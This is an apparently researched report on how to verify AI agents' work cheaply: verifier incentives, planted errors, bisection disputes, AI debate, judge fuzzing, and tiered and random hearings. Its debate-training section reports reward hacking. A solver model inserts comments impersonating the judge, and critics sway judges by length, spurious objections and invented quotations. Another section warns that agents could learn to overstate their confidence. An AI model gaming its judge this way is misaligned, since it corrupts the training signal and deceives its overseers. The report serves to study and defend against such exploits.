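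A third party will look for errors only if it gains by doing so. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) called this problem the verifier's dilemma in a study of Ethereum, where miners competed to add blocks of transactions to the blockchain and were supposed to check each other's blocks without pay. In *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) explain that a miner who checked a long computation fell behind in competing to add the next block, while one who skipped the check risked building on an invalid block. They attribute a split in the Bitcoin network in July 2015 to the same dilemma.

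Paying checkers for the errors they find does not solve the problem. A forum post, *Great post from Ed Felten on why verifiers are hard*, makes the point with an analogy: "If cops are paid per crime solved, there will be no police." Suppose a check costs 1 and a caught error pays 50. If 1% of the work contains an error, a check earns 0.5 on average, so nobody checks. Careless or dishonest work then carries no risk, and errors become more common. At an error rate of 3%, a check earns 1.5, so checkers return and errors decline. The rate therefore tends toward 2%, where checking breaks even.

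A reward of 100 would lower the break-even rate to 1%, but no finite reward makes it worthwhile to check work that never contains errors. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) proves more generally that if checkers report only success or failure, no payment scheme has an equilibrium in which workers and checkers are both always honest.

Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, studies the dilemma in systems that process transactions outside the main blockchain. An optimistic rollup posts its results on the main chain and treats them as correct unless someone challenges them, usually within seven days. Workers put up a stake, and a successful challenger receives half of it. In Landis's example, the stake is 24 times the cost of a check, and an undetected fraud brings in 576 times that cost. A caught fraud then pays the challenger 12 times the cost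 of a check, so checking breaks even when the worker cheats one time in twelve. In equilibrium, the checker looks 96% of the time and the worker still cheats at that rate. (Landis's own solution has the worker cheating about 30% of the time, but the checker would then do best to check every time, so it is not an equilibrium.)

### Planted errors

A system can give checkers a reason to keep looking by adding errors on purpose. In the first example, planting errors in another 2% of the work raises the average reward for a check from 0.5 to 1.5. If the checks then eliminate the real errors, the reward falls to 1, which just covers the cost of checking, so the system should plant slightly more than 2%. The organiser still has to pay about 1 per check, but someone who approves everything without looking earns nothing.

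Truebit, as Teutsch and Reitwießner designed it, uses this method for computations that are too large for Ethereum itself.

1. The worker submits a correct and an incorrect answer, both sealed.
2. A random draw decides whether this task gets a planted error. It combines a secret number chosen earlier by the worker with blockchain data that nobody could have known in advance. If the draw calls for an error, the worker must present the incorrect answer.
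3. Checkers decide whether to challenge the answer before they learn the result of the draw.
4. If the error was planted, the challengers share a jackpot. The worker then reveals the correct answer, so the customer still gets it.

About one task in 1,000 gets a planted error, so the jackpot has to be at least 1,000 times the cost of a check. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that customers would have to pay a tax of 5 to 50 times the cost of the task to fund the jackpot.

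Such large prizes attract people who want to win them without checking, and the paper calls this Truebit's "Achilles' heel". Planted errors also stop working if checkers can tell where they are. A dishonest worker could publish the secret number early to show that a task contains no planted error. In the first example, checking that task would again earn only 0.5, so nobody would check it and a false answer would pass. If someone reports such a leak, Truebit discards the worker's answers, destroys half of the worker's deposit and gives the other half to whoever reported it. Landis points out that if only the organiser's own computers make deliberate mistakes, checkers may check those computers and ignore the rest.

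The content of an error can also reveal that it was planted. Truebit's checkers see only a sealed answer, so they have to do the computation to know whether it is wrong. An error planted in an agent's code or research report would have to resemble the agent's real mistakes, or checkers could learn to spot planted errors and still miss the real ones.

Another option is to pay for proof that someone did the work. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes that several workers do each task and each submit a record of their steps. Each record includes the worker's own secret, so workers cannot copy one another. This method suits computations, but reading a report carefully leaves no comparable record.

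### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Once a challenger has found an error, a judge has to confirm it, but the judge may not have enough computing power to repeat the whole computation. Suppose two parties agree on the starting state of a million-step computation but disagree on the final state, and each has recorded the full state after every step. The judge compares their records at step 500,000. If these match, the first disagreement is in the second half, and otherwise in the first. After 20 such halvings, one step remains, and the parties agree on the state before it but not on the state after it. The judge carries out this step and sees who is wrong.

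In each round of Truebit's version, the worker publishes short digital fingerprints of the recorded states at several points, and cannot change those states afterwards. The challenger replies with the number of the first fingerprint that doesn't match its own record. Whoever fails to answer in time loses. With ten fingerprints per round, a dispute over a million steps takes six rounds. *TAO* (2025) lists Arbitrum and OP Stack, two major rollup systems, among those that settle disputes with this kind of game.

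*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to machine learning. A client hires two or more companies to train the same model. If their results differ, a referee finds the first training step where they diverge, and then the first operation within that step where they diverge. Checking one operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. If the companies save 20 checkpoints at each level, a dispute requires them to repeat less than 6% of the training. The client gets the correct result as long as at least one company is honest, but if all of them cheat, the referee accepts a wrong one.

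A judge who only has to carry out one step will almost always be right, which is more than reliable enough for challengers with bonds at stake. But the method needs an exact record that any honest party would reproduce, and neural networks do not automatically provide one. Computers round their results, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and different chips add numbers in different orders. Two honest companies could therefore disagree. Arun and colleagues fix the order of operations, which adds about 60% overhead to training or running a small Llama model. *TAO* instead allows small differences, and has a committee vote when the mathematical limits on those differences are too loose to settle a dispute.

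The method cannot settle questions of interpretation. In the dispute over Strategy's bitcoin sale, traders could agree on when the company sold and when it disclosed the sale, and still disagree about whether the contract required disclosure in May. A judge had no step to recompute. Halving also cannot correct a faulty test suite, because it can only show that the tests ran properly and that the agent's program passed them. In the Django task, no test used a password that was not already text, so a judge would find every step correct and the false positive would stand.

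### Debate between AI models

Debate is meant to extend this narrowing to arguments in ordinary language. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. Two models argue about an answer, and a judge rewards the winner. In the common version where one model is a critic, the critic's reward is higher when the judge rejects the answer, which gives it an incentive to expose false positives.

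*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large code change. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value. The author of the code traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a single call to a software library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the product uses a different version. The judge then only has to look up which version the product uses.

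The 2018 paper supported the idea with a theoretical result. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains that a judge with limited computing power could in principle certify answers to any problem in PSPACE, a class of problems that need only a moderate amount of memory but may take an enormous amount of time to solve. The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and does not show that training would produce good debaters. The 2026 paper argues that research on supervising AI should focus on what models can learn.

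### Obfuscated arguments

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. Suppose a number is the product of two very large secret primes, and a debater claims that the number is prime. A fast test shows that the claim is false without revealing the factors. The dishonest debater then divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. The honest opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to find out which. If the opponent challenges the wrong range, the dishonest debater wins. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that it also arose unplanned in earlier experiments. Halving avoids the problem because both parties have a full record and can see where their records diverge.

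In prover-estimator debate, the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. The prover divides the argument into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks one claim and labels its probability too high or too low. Its reward is the size of the error if it is right about the direction, and minus that amount if it is wrong.

Suppose one of the ten claims in an argument is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can identify it. The estimator gives each claim a 90% probability of being true. If the prover challenges one of these probabilities as too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, which averages to zero. The estimator can still judge the whole argument false, because one of its claims must be. The prover is also rewarded for how well its answer matches the estimator's initial opinion, so a false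 answer earns little of that reward too.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can hold a dishonest prover to this kind of result without needing much more computing power than the prover. An honest prover can win too, but only if it can answer all the smaller claims itself and its argument is not too sensitive to errors in them. They measure this sensitivity with a stability factor, *k*. If each smaller claim has at most a small probability *e* of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most *k* × *e* of being wrong.

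Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The conclusion that most studies support the drug has a *k* of 4, because it holds until about a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong. An argument that fails if any one of its ten claims is false has a *k* of 10. The honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/*k*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels of smaller claims. With three levels, that is 1/256 for a *k* of 4 and 1/10,000 for a *k* of 10. Rewards this small could easily be hard to distinguish from random variation in training.

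The protocol therefore deals with the obfuscation problem by rejecting fragile arguments, whether true or false, so it accepts fewer false arguments but rejects more true ones. The amount of computation the estimator needs also rises steeply with the number of claims at each level. In July 2026 the researchers corrected an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability. The paper reports no experiments.

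### How models and people judge debates

Experiments have used simpler debates. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In each pair, a weaker model judged a stronger one's solutions to programming or logic puzzles. The solver argued for its own solution, either alone or against a critic that could agree or disagree. Adding the critic lowered ρ+ by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points in three pairs and left ρ− roughly unchanged. It made no difference in the other two.

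Two conditions separated the successes from the failures. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the two failed pairs, judges checked solutions much less often after receiving a critic's claims. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test both conditions before relying on a critic. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

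People may judge debates better than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), researchers recorded what judges believed before the debate, to separate its effect from prior knowledge. Debate made human judges more accurate, especially those who were unsure at first. The effect on weaker AI judges ranged from significant gains in accuracy to losses.

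### Training with a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) went further and trained the debaters. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether each answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

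Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge. By 30% of the way through training, it was inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic in about 90% of its solutions. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when a program checked answers against the true ones, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. More importantly, accuracy with the critic stayed near its peak as training continued. A developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy peaks, so cannot choose to stop training there.

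This result depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic learned to sway the judge by writing at length, and it won on almost all problems. A critic trained this way is rewarded for persuading the judge, whether or not the solution is wrong. Even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, it learned to attack nearly everything. Kenton and colleagues think that players in debate training will likely exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver became more accurate but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections.

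When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its written reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words, the critic invented quotations and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge. Elasky and colleagues found instead that further rounds add nothing, perhaps because their models had not trained for debate and their judges were less restricted.

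Another test shows how much the judge limits the method. Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train a critic to persuade the judge of the correct verdict, but the critic improved only slowly. When they trained the critic to give the verdict directly, it learned to do so accurately. It could therefore recognise wrong solutions but had trouble convincing the judge. It is still unknown whether debate would also help on tasks without a clear right answer.

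### Searching a judge for errors before training

A developer can also look for false positives before there is an agent to exploit them. This removes the verifier's dilemma, because the developer can produce as many wrong answers as needed instead of waiting for an agent to make errors. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) adapts fuzzing, which tests software with large numbers of unusual inputs. A program alters answers in ways that should make most of them wrong, for example by putting the correct number somewhere in the text but giving a different final answer. A lenient and a strict version of the judge then rule on each one. The developer learns what to fix from the answers that only the lenient version accepts.

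Ray built faulty judges for arithmetic, commands to software tools and short Python programs. Over ten runs, they accepted 83%, 87% and 56% of the wrong answers, respectively, while the strict versions accepted none. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary judges, because Ray put the faults in deliberately. The results on repairs are more useful. In one sequence of fixes, the arithmetic judge at first accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced this to 28, and comparing numbers more exactly reduced it to zero. The code judge accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs when it counted printed text as a result, 26 when it checked the values that functions returned, and none once it also ran hidden tests.

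Ray also tested existing open-source checkers. One called math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all 10, the correct value appeared in the text but not as a properly marked final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but could read only 76 of the 100 test answers, compared with 90 for math-verify. A third checker accepted no wrong answers because it could not read any of the inputs. A low ρ+ is meaningful only alongside ρ−, since a judge that rejects everything has a ρ+ of zero but also a *J* of zero.

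Simple search found the planted faults quickly. It chose from a fixed set of answer templates and fooled the arithmetic judge within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials, and within four in all 100. When Ray then repeatedly favoured the templates that earned the most reward, the average reward from the faulty arithmetic judge reached about 0.97, but only 15–17% of the answers were correct. Reward and correctness matched exactly with the strict judge, but only because that judge was also the measure of correctness.

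Ray did not train a language model, so the experiments do not show which faults a real agent would find. Zhang's check addresses that question more directly because it sampled a model's own programs before training, but it can miss exploits that the model learns later. Fuzzing can find some of those early, but only if its designer has thought of the kind of wrong answer they use.

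## When should a case pass from a cheap judge to a costly one?

Critics and fuzzing reduce a judge's errors but do not eliminate them, and a judge that developers can fully trust is usually too expensive to use on every case. In tiered judging, a cheap judge rules on every case, and some then go to a costlier judge, such as a stronger model or a person. UMA works this way, but a case goes up only if a challenger risks a bond. An automated system can instead pass a case up when the cheap judge's confidence seems low.

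A hearing is worth its price if

(cheap judge's chance of error − costly judge's chance of error) × harm of a wrong ruling > cost of the hearing.

If a hearing costs $20 and a wrong ruling does $200 of harm, the hearing has to lower the chance of error by more than 10 percentage points to be worth holding. Nobody knows the cheap judge's chance of error on a particular case, so the system has to rely on some visible sign of it.

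### Three AI models as a resolver

Kota tested two such signs, disagreement between models and low stated confidence, on 1,189 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. All the markets closed in May 2025 or later, so the models were unlikely to have seen the outcomes in training. DeepSeek V3, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and an OpenAI model each answered yes or no to every question and stated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Kota's text calls the OpenAI model GPT-5 Nano, but the tables call it GPT-4o. For each question, a search engine supplied up to ten sources published no later than a day after the market's resolution date, and all three models read the same ones.

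| Arrangement | Agreement with Kalshi's ruling |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's model alone | 82.34% |
| DeepSeek alone | 82.42% |
| Llama alone | 81.24% |
| Independent answers, majority vote | 82.93% |
| Independent answers, votes weighted by confidence | 83.43% |
| Deliberation: models read each other's reasoning, then vote | 76.11% |

The best arrangement got only 12 more questions right than DeepSeek alone. The counts do not support Kota's explanation that deliberation did poorly because confident models talked others out of correct answers. After reading the others' reasoning, the models changed 88 of 3,567 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. Most of the gap between deliberation and the independent arrangement existed before any model had read another's reasoning. When all three models agreed in the first round of deliberation, they were right 80% of the time, compared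 with 88% in the independent arrangement. Some other difference in the set-up, perhaps in the prompts, is a likelier cause, so this is weak evidence against deliberation.

### The routing rule and its cost

Agreement and confidence together separated easy questions from hard ones. Kota divided the questions at the median confidence, 0.91.

| Votes | Average confidence | Questions | Majority right | Wrong rulings |
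|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | High | 563 | 97.87% | 12 |
| Unanimous | Low | 415 | 75.42% | 102 |
| Two to one | High | 46 | 56.52% | 20 |
| Two to one | Low | 165 | 58.18% | 69 |

Kota proposes automatically settling only the questions with unanimous, high-confidence answers, which make up 47% of the total, and sending the rest to people. People would then review 191 of the 203 questions that the majority got wrong.

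The table gives estimates for 1,000 questions, assuming that a hearing takes 13 minutes and that people err on 2% of the questions they hear. Thirteen minutes is the time an expert needed per question in the audit by Bosse and colleagues.

| What people hear | Hearings | Hours | Wrong rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 171 |
| Split votes only | 177 | 38 | 99 |
| Everything except unanimous, high-confidence rulings | 530 | 115 | 21 |
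| Everything | 1,000 | 217 | 20 |

Under Kota's rule, the models settle 470 questions with about 10 errors and people settle the other 530 with about 11, for a total error rate of 2.1%. Having people judge the 470 as well would take another 102 hours and prevent less than one error, because people are hardly more accurate than the models on those questions.

The 2% error rate for people is an assumption, because Kota did not measure their accuracy, and they get the harder questions. If they erred on 10% of these, the total error would be 6.3%. The models' 97.87% accuracy is also uncertain. Kota set the cutoff and measured the accuracy on the same questions, and 12 errors in 563 are compatible with a true error rate between about 1.2% and 3.7%. The real range is wider, because the 1,189 questions come from only 703 markets and errors on related questions tend to occur together.

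Looking up the answer in a database is sometimes a better remedy for a doubtful case than a hearing. The confidence-weighted vote was right on 93% of sports questions but only 66% of cryptocurrency questions. Many of the cryptocurrency questions are about a price at an exact time, which is hard to find with a general search engine but available immediately in a price database. Kota suggests sending such questions to a database first.

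### AI models on disputed markets

Disputed markets are a harder test. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested five models with web search on 259 disputed Polymarket questions that UMA's process had since settled. They told the models to use only information from before the decision, ran each model three times and took its most common answer. DeepSeek V3.1 matched the official ruling on 89.58% of the questions, Alibaba's Qwen Max on 89.19% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 88.03%. The two OpenAI models matched it on 78.38% and 71.43%.

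A model's rate of agreement with UMA can differ from its accuracy because UMA can rule wrongly. In the Ukraine mineral-deal market, a model that answered "no" would count as wrong, although public evidence showed no qualifying deal. If UMA's rulings were right 90% of the time, a model that matched 89.6% of them could be right between 79.6% and 99.6% of the time, depending on whether it disagreed with UMA's correct rulings or its mistakes. Some of these rulings may also have been made without a vote, because a question needed only one dispute to enter the sample and a first dispute does not trigger a vote.

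Some disputes have no fact for a better judge to find. In one market, people traded over $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Traders disagreed about whether that was a suit, and UMA ruled "no".

A question's wording seems to be a poor guide to whether the ruling on it will be disputed. Wen and colleagues gave four models the written rules of 549 disputed and 549 undisputed markets. The best model sorted 57% of them correctly and the worst 40%, where guessing would get 50%. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mostly from how events and news reports develop. If so, the decision to pass a case up has to wait until there is evidence and a provisional ruling to examine.

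### A confidence threshold with a guarantee

Kota's cutoff of 0.91 carries no guarantee for new questions. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, describe how to choose one that does. Their judges decide which of two AI answers people would prefer. The developer sets a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and collects a calibration set of a few hundred cases that people have already judged. The threshold comes from a search:

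1. Start with a very high threshold, such as 0.999, and select the calibration cases on which the judge's confidence reaches it.
2. Count how often the judge disagrees with people on those cases, and calculate an upper limit for the true rate of disagreement.
3. If the upper limit is within the target, lower the threshold and repeat. Keep the last threshold that passes.

Suppose the target is at most 10% disagreement, and the developer accepts a 10% risk of choosing a threshold that misses it. At one threshold, the judge is confident on 200 cases and disagrees with people on 12 of them, or 6%. The upper limit on the true disagreement rate is about 9%, so this threshold passes. At a lower threshold, the judge is confident on 300 cases and disagrees on 27, or 9%. The upper limit is about 11.5%, so this threshold fails even though the observed rate is below 10%.

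When Jung and colleagues set a threshold for GPT-4 from the observed rate alone, without this margin, the judge met the target in about half of 1,000 random trials. Their full method met it in about 91%.

The method works with various measures of confidence, but a poor measure leaves few cases above the threshold. Models tend to overstate their confidence when asked to state it. Jung and colleagues instead show the model examples of several people's past choices, one person at a time, and average its predictions of what each would choose. Confidence is low when the predictions differ. For GPT-4, this halved the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

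They then chained three judges, from the small Mistral-7B through GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, with each sending the next any case where its confidence was low. On real conversations with chatbots, GPT-4's rulings matched people's about 78% of the time when it had to rule on every case. With a target of 85% agreement, the chain ruled on 63% of the cases and left the rest undecided. GPT-4 made fewer than a fifth of the chain's rulings. The procedure does not depend on these particular models, which are now old.

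The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others, and the method still met its target in over 90% of trials. Training departs further from the assumption because the agent's work keeps changing. Suppose the judge always confidently approves one kind of wrong answer, and such answers make up 1% of its confident cases at calibration, well within a 10% error target. If training raises their share to 40%, the judge will be wrong in at least 40% of its confident rulings, with no drop in its confidence. The developer therefore has to repeat the calibration during training, as with audits of the error rates.

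### Why panels disappoint

AI judges tend to make the same mistakes, so a majority vote improves on a single judge less than it would if they erred independently. With independent errors, nine judges who are each right 85% of the time would produce a correct majority about 99% of the time. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared mistakes reduce that gain.

Nine leading models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Each of 1,000 pairs of sentences came with the opinions of 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common opinion as correct. If *φ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors, *k* judges are worth

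*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent votes. Here *φ* was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. A hundred judges with the same correlation would be worth 2.5.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli estimates that nine judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have been right about 94% of the time. On three other data sets, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, but a developer needs the right answers to know which judge is best.

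Drawing judges from different developers did not help much. Errors by Anthropic's and Google's models had a correlation of 0.60, higher than the 0.44 between two OpenAI models. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when they could use the right answers to set the weights.

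Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings that the models share, because people also disagreed on many of the sentence pairs. But on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes.

The same problem explains why Kota's three models gained so little from voting. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, so by Kohli's formula the three models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 91% of the time instead of 83%. Part of the correlation probably comes from giving all three models the same ten sources, and having each model search separately might reduce it.

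A panel is more useful for detecting doubtful cases than for deciding them. Kohli's panel was right on 90.9% of the pairs where it was unanimous and 63.1% of the others. Kota's figures were similar, at 88% and 58%. But the 9.1% error rate on unanimous pairs is far higher than the 0.02% Kohli calculates for independent judges.

### Errors that no judge doubts

If a case goes to a costlier judge only when the first judges disagree, an error they all share will not be caught. One of Kota's questions was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode in the 51st season of the American comedy show *Saturday Night Live*. The sources included lists of hosts, but none mentioned him, so all three models ruled "no", although he did host. Another question was whether a budget law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, a US health programme. The sources implied a cut of about $825 billion,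 but all three models ruled "no" because no source confirmed that the bill had become law.

Letting models answer "cannot tell" might have sent both questions to a person. It would help less with exploitable errors, where the evidence seems complete and the work looks right. Sending only doubtful cases to a hearing can even help select for such errors during training. Wrong answers that the judges disagree on go to a hearing and earn no reward, so the wrong answers that all the judges approve become more common. In a market, someone could cause such an error deliberately by planting a misleading article for all three models to read.

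Random hearings can find these errors because a case's appearance doesn't affect its chance of selection. If a share *e* of the confident rulings is wrong, *n* random hearings find at least one wrong ruling with probability

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

A 95% chance of finding at least one wrong ruling takes 14 random hearings if a fifth of the rulings are wrong, 59 if 5% are wrong, and 299 if 1% are. Random hearings therefore take longer to detect a rare exploit than a widespread one. In the example of 1,000 market questions, hearing one in twenty of the 470 automatic rulings would add 24 hearings, or about 5 hours, to the existing 115 hours.

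*Scaling prediction markets with meta-markets* (Dentosal, 2024) combines random and targeted hearings, following an idea for courts that it credits to the economist Robin Hanson. Traders bet on whether an arbitrator would confirm each ruling. Arbitrators then hear a random sample of cases, weighted towards uncertain ones, and the market's prediction decides whether the other rulings stand. Unlike a panel of similar models, the market gives anyone who notices a confident mistake a reason to bet against it. Dentosal worries that too few people would trade in such markets.

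Every case also needs a minimum chance of a hearing, say one in twenty. If the chance depended only on the traders' uncertainty, an exploit that fooled them too would almost never get a hearing. The minimum also lets the organiser estimate the overall error rate, by counting each error found among cases selected at that one-in-twenty chance as twenty errors.

### How much trusted judging does training need?

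Undoing an error's effect on training takes far more trusted rulings than finding the error. Egashira and colleagues tested this by using a perfect judge in place of their faulty ones at regular intervals. When a fault had only made learning stop early, using the perfect judge at every tenth step was mostly enough to keep the models improving, though more slowly. When a fault had caused a collapse, using the perfect judge at every tenth step only delayed the collapse slightly, and preventing it required using that judge at every second step.

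Even then, most of the models kept using the exploit. They learned to combine it with correct arithmetic, so the faulty judge approved everything they did. A model learns nothing when all its attempts get the same ruling, so nearly all further learning came from the steps that used the perfect judge.

Each step used 256 attempts, so over 500 steps the perfect judge would rule on 12,800 attempts if used at one step in ten, and 64,000 if used at one in two. At 13 minutes per attempt, a person would need about 2,800 hours to judge the 12,800. The 256 attempts at each step covered only 64 problems, so a person could instead work out the right answer to each problem once and let a program compare the attempts with it. At one step in ten, this would take about 690 hours, but it works only for tasks with a single right answer.

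Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, studied which problems are worth such an effort. They trained models on mathematics problems and supplied true answers for 20% of the problems. For the rest, most of the methods they compared treated the model's own most common answer as correct. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model.

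| Problems with true answers | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20%, chosen at random | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20%, chosen by how varied the model's answers were | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| 20%, chosen by predicted distortion of training | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Random choice was no better than having no true answers at all, and training eventually collapsed. Training also collapsed when the choice was based on how varied the model's answers were. The scores do not show these collapses because Wang and colleagues aim to score the best version of the model from each run.

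The successful method is meant to find problems where a wrong key would distort training most. It measures the distance between two lists of GRPO weights, one computed with the true answer and one with the model's most common answer. Suppose five of eight attempts agree on a wrong answer, one gives the right answer, and two give other wrong answers. Using the most common answer as the key gives the correct attempt a weight of −1.29, while using the true answer gives it +2.65. Over all eight attempts, the distance is 4.9. It would be 2.8 if no attempt were correct, and zero if the most common answer were right.

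Nobody can calculate this distance without the true answer, so two small classifiers predict it from signs such as the spread of answers and the length of the attempts. The first picks out problems where the model's most common answer is probably right, and training treats that answer as correct. The second ranks the other problems by predicted distance. The highest-ranked problems get true answers, and training leaves out the rest.

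In Gupta and Joshi's summary, labels for 20% of problems prevented collapse when the problems were targeted but not when they were chosen at random. Leaving out problems with unreliable answer keys seems to have mattered as much as the targeting. When Wang and colleagues changed the other methods to drop every problem without a true answer, all of them improved, including random selection. Much of the harm had come from wrong answer keys on the other 80% of problems.

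This is compatible with the case for random hearings, which detect errors well but do little to repair their effects. If a fifth of an agent's approved work exploits the judge, 20 random hearings out of 1,000 will almost certainly reveal the problem, but about 98% of the undeserved rewards will stay in place. Targeted hearings can remove more of them for the same effort if the system can identify which cases to target. The classifiers of Wang and colleagues learn from the problems they select, so they may never get a true answer for a kind of mistake they classify as reliable.

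A developer with capacity for 100 hearings per 1,000 attempts could use 80 for the most doubtful cases and 20 for a random sample of the confident approvals. If 3 of those 20 are wrong, the error rate among confident approvals is probably between 5% and 36%. That range is too wide for correcting the rewards, but it is reason enough to stop rewarding that kind of work until someone repairs the judge, and to direct the next targeted hearings at similar cases.

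## How would a dispute procedure work in the training of AI agents?

Targeted hearings require a way to find the doubtful cases. In training, the agent could contest wrong rejections of its own work, and a second model could contest wrong acceptances, much as traders dispute an oracle's rulings. But the procedure has to work without several things that traders have and agents lack.

### What does not carry over

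An agent has no money, so its bond has to be either reward or a budget that the developer controls. If the bond is reward, an agent that appeals and loses might get −0.25 instead of 0. GRPO can distort this penalty because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all eight attempts in a group are wrong, the judge rejects them all, and one appeals and loses. That attempt gets a weight of −2.65 whether the penalty is 0.01 or 1, and the seven that did not appeal each get +0.38 for wrong work. The developer could leave out the division or use a budget instead. For example, each group could have one hearing, which goes to the rejected attempt with the highest stated confidence. Agents would then learn to overstate their confidence unless they were also penalized for losing a hearing.

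A market can refund traders after a wrong ruling, as Polymarket once did. An update to a model's weights is harder to undo, because the changed model produces the next attempts, and later updates depend on those attempts. The developer would have to return to a copy of the model from before the update and repeat the training that followed. Rulings should therefore be final before they are used in training.

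Oracles also rely on voters who judge independently, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Sending an appeal to a larger panel of copies would therefore use much more compute for little gain in accuracy.

Finally, users can leave an oracle they distrust, and Augur's fork depends on this. An agent in training cannot switch judges, so the developer cannot learn from departures that the last-resort judge has gone wrong. Someone outside the training team should therefore check that judge's rulings from time to time.

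### Six steps and a batch of 1,000 attempts

A procedure that allows for these differences could run as follows.

1. The developer fixes the text of the rule for each task and gives it a version number.
2. A cheap judge issues a provisional ruling on each attempt.
3. The agent may appeal a rejection.
4. A separate challenger may contest an acceptance.
5. The last-resort judge hears the contested cases and a random share of the others.
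6. Training uses the rulings only once they are final.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts, of which 600 are correct, and the cheap judge misjudges 10% of both the correct and the wrong attempts. It then rejects 60 correct attempts and accepts 40 wrong ones. The agent appeals 90% of the wrong rejections and 10% of the right ones, for a total of 90 appeals. The challenger contests 70% of the wrong acceptances and 2% of the right ones, or about 39 cases. The last-resort judge is right 95% of the time. These rates are invented for illustration, and the table leaves out the random hearings.

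| Stage | Hearings | Correct work rejected | Wrong work accepted | ρ− | ρ+ | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional rulings | 0 | 60 | 40 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0.80 |
| After appeals | 90 | 9 | 42 | 1.5% | 10.5% | 0.88 |
| After appeals and challenges | 129 | 9 | 15 | 1.5% | 3.8% | 0.95 |
| Last-resort judge hears everything | 1,000 | 30 | 20 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0.90 |

Appeals alone raise *J* from 0.80 to 0.88, entirely by reducing false negatives. They slightly raise the false positive rate, because the last-resort judge mistakenly accepts about two of the 36 unjustified appeals. Only the challenger lowers that rate. At 13 minutes per hearing, the 129 hearings take about 28 hours, compared with 217 hours for hearing every case.

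The procedure also does better than having the last-resort judge hear every case. Wrong rulings are much more likely than correct ones to reach a hearing, so the judge has few chances to overturn correct rulings by mistake. This advantage depends on the agent appealing selectively. If it appealed all 420 rejections, *J* after the appeals would be 0.85 instead of 0.88.

It also depends on the last-resort judge not sharing the cheap judge's mistakes. If the last-resort judge were right in only 60% of the cases that the cheap judge got wrong, *J* would end at 0.89, and the challenger would lose more than half of its cases.

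### Fixing the rule

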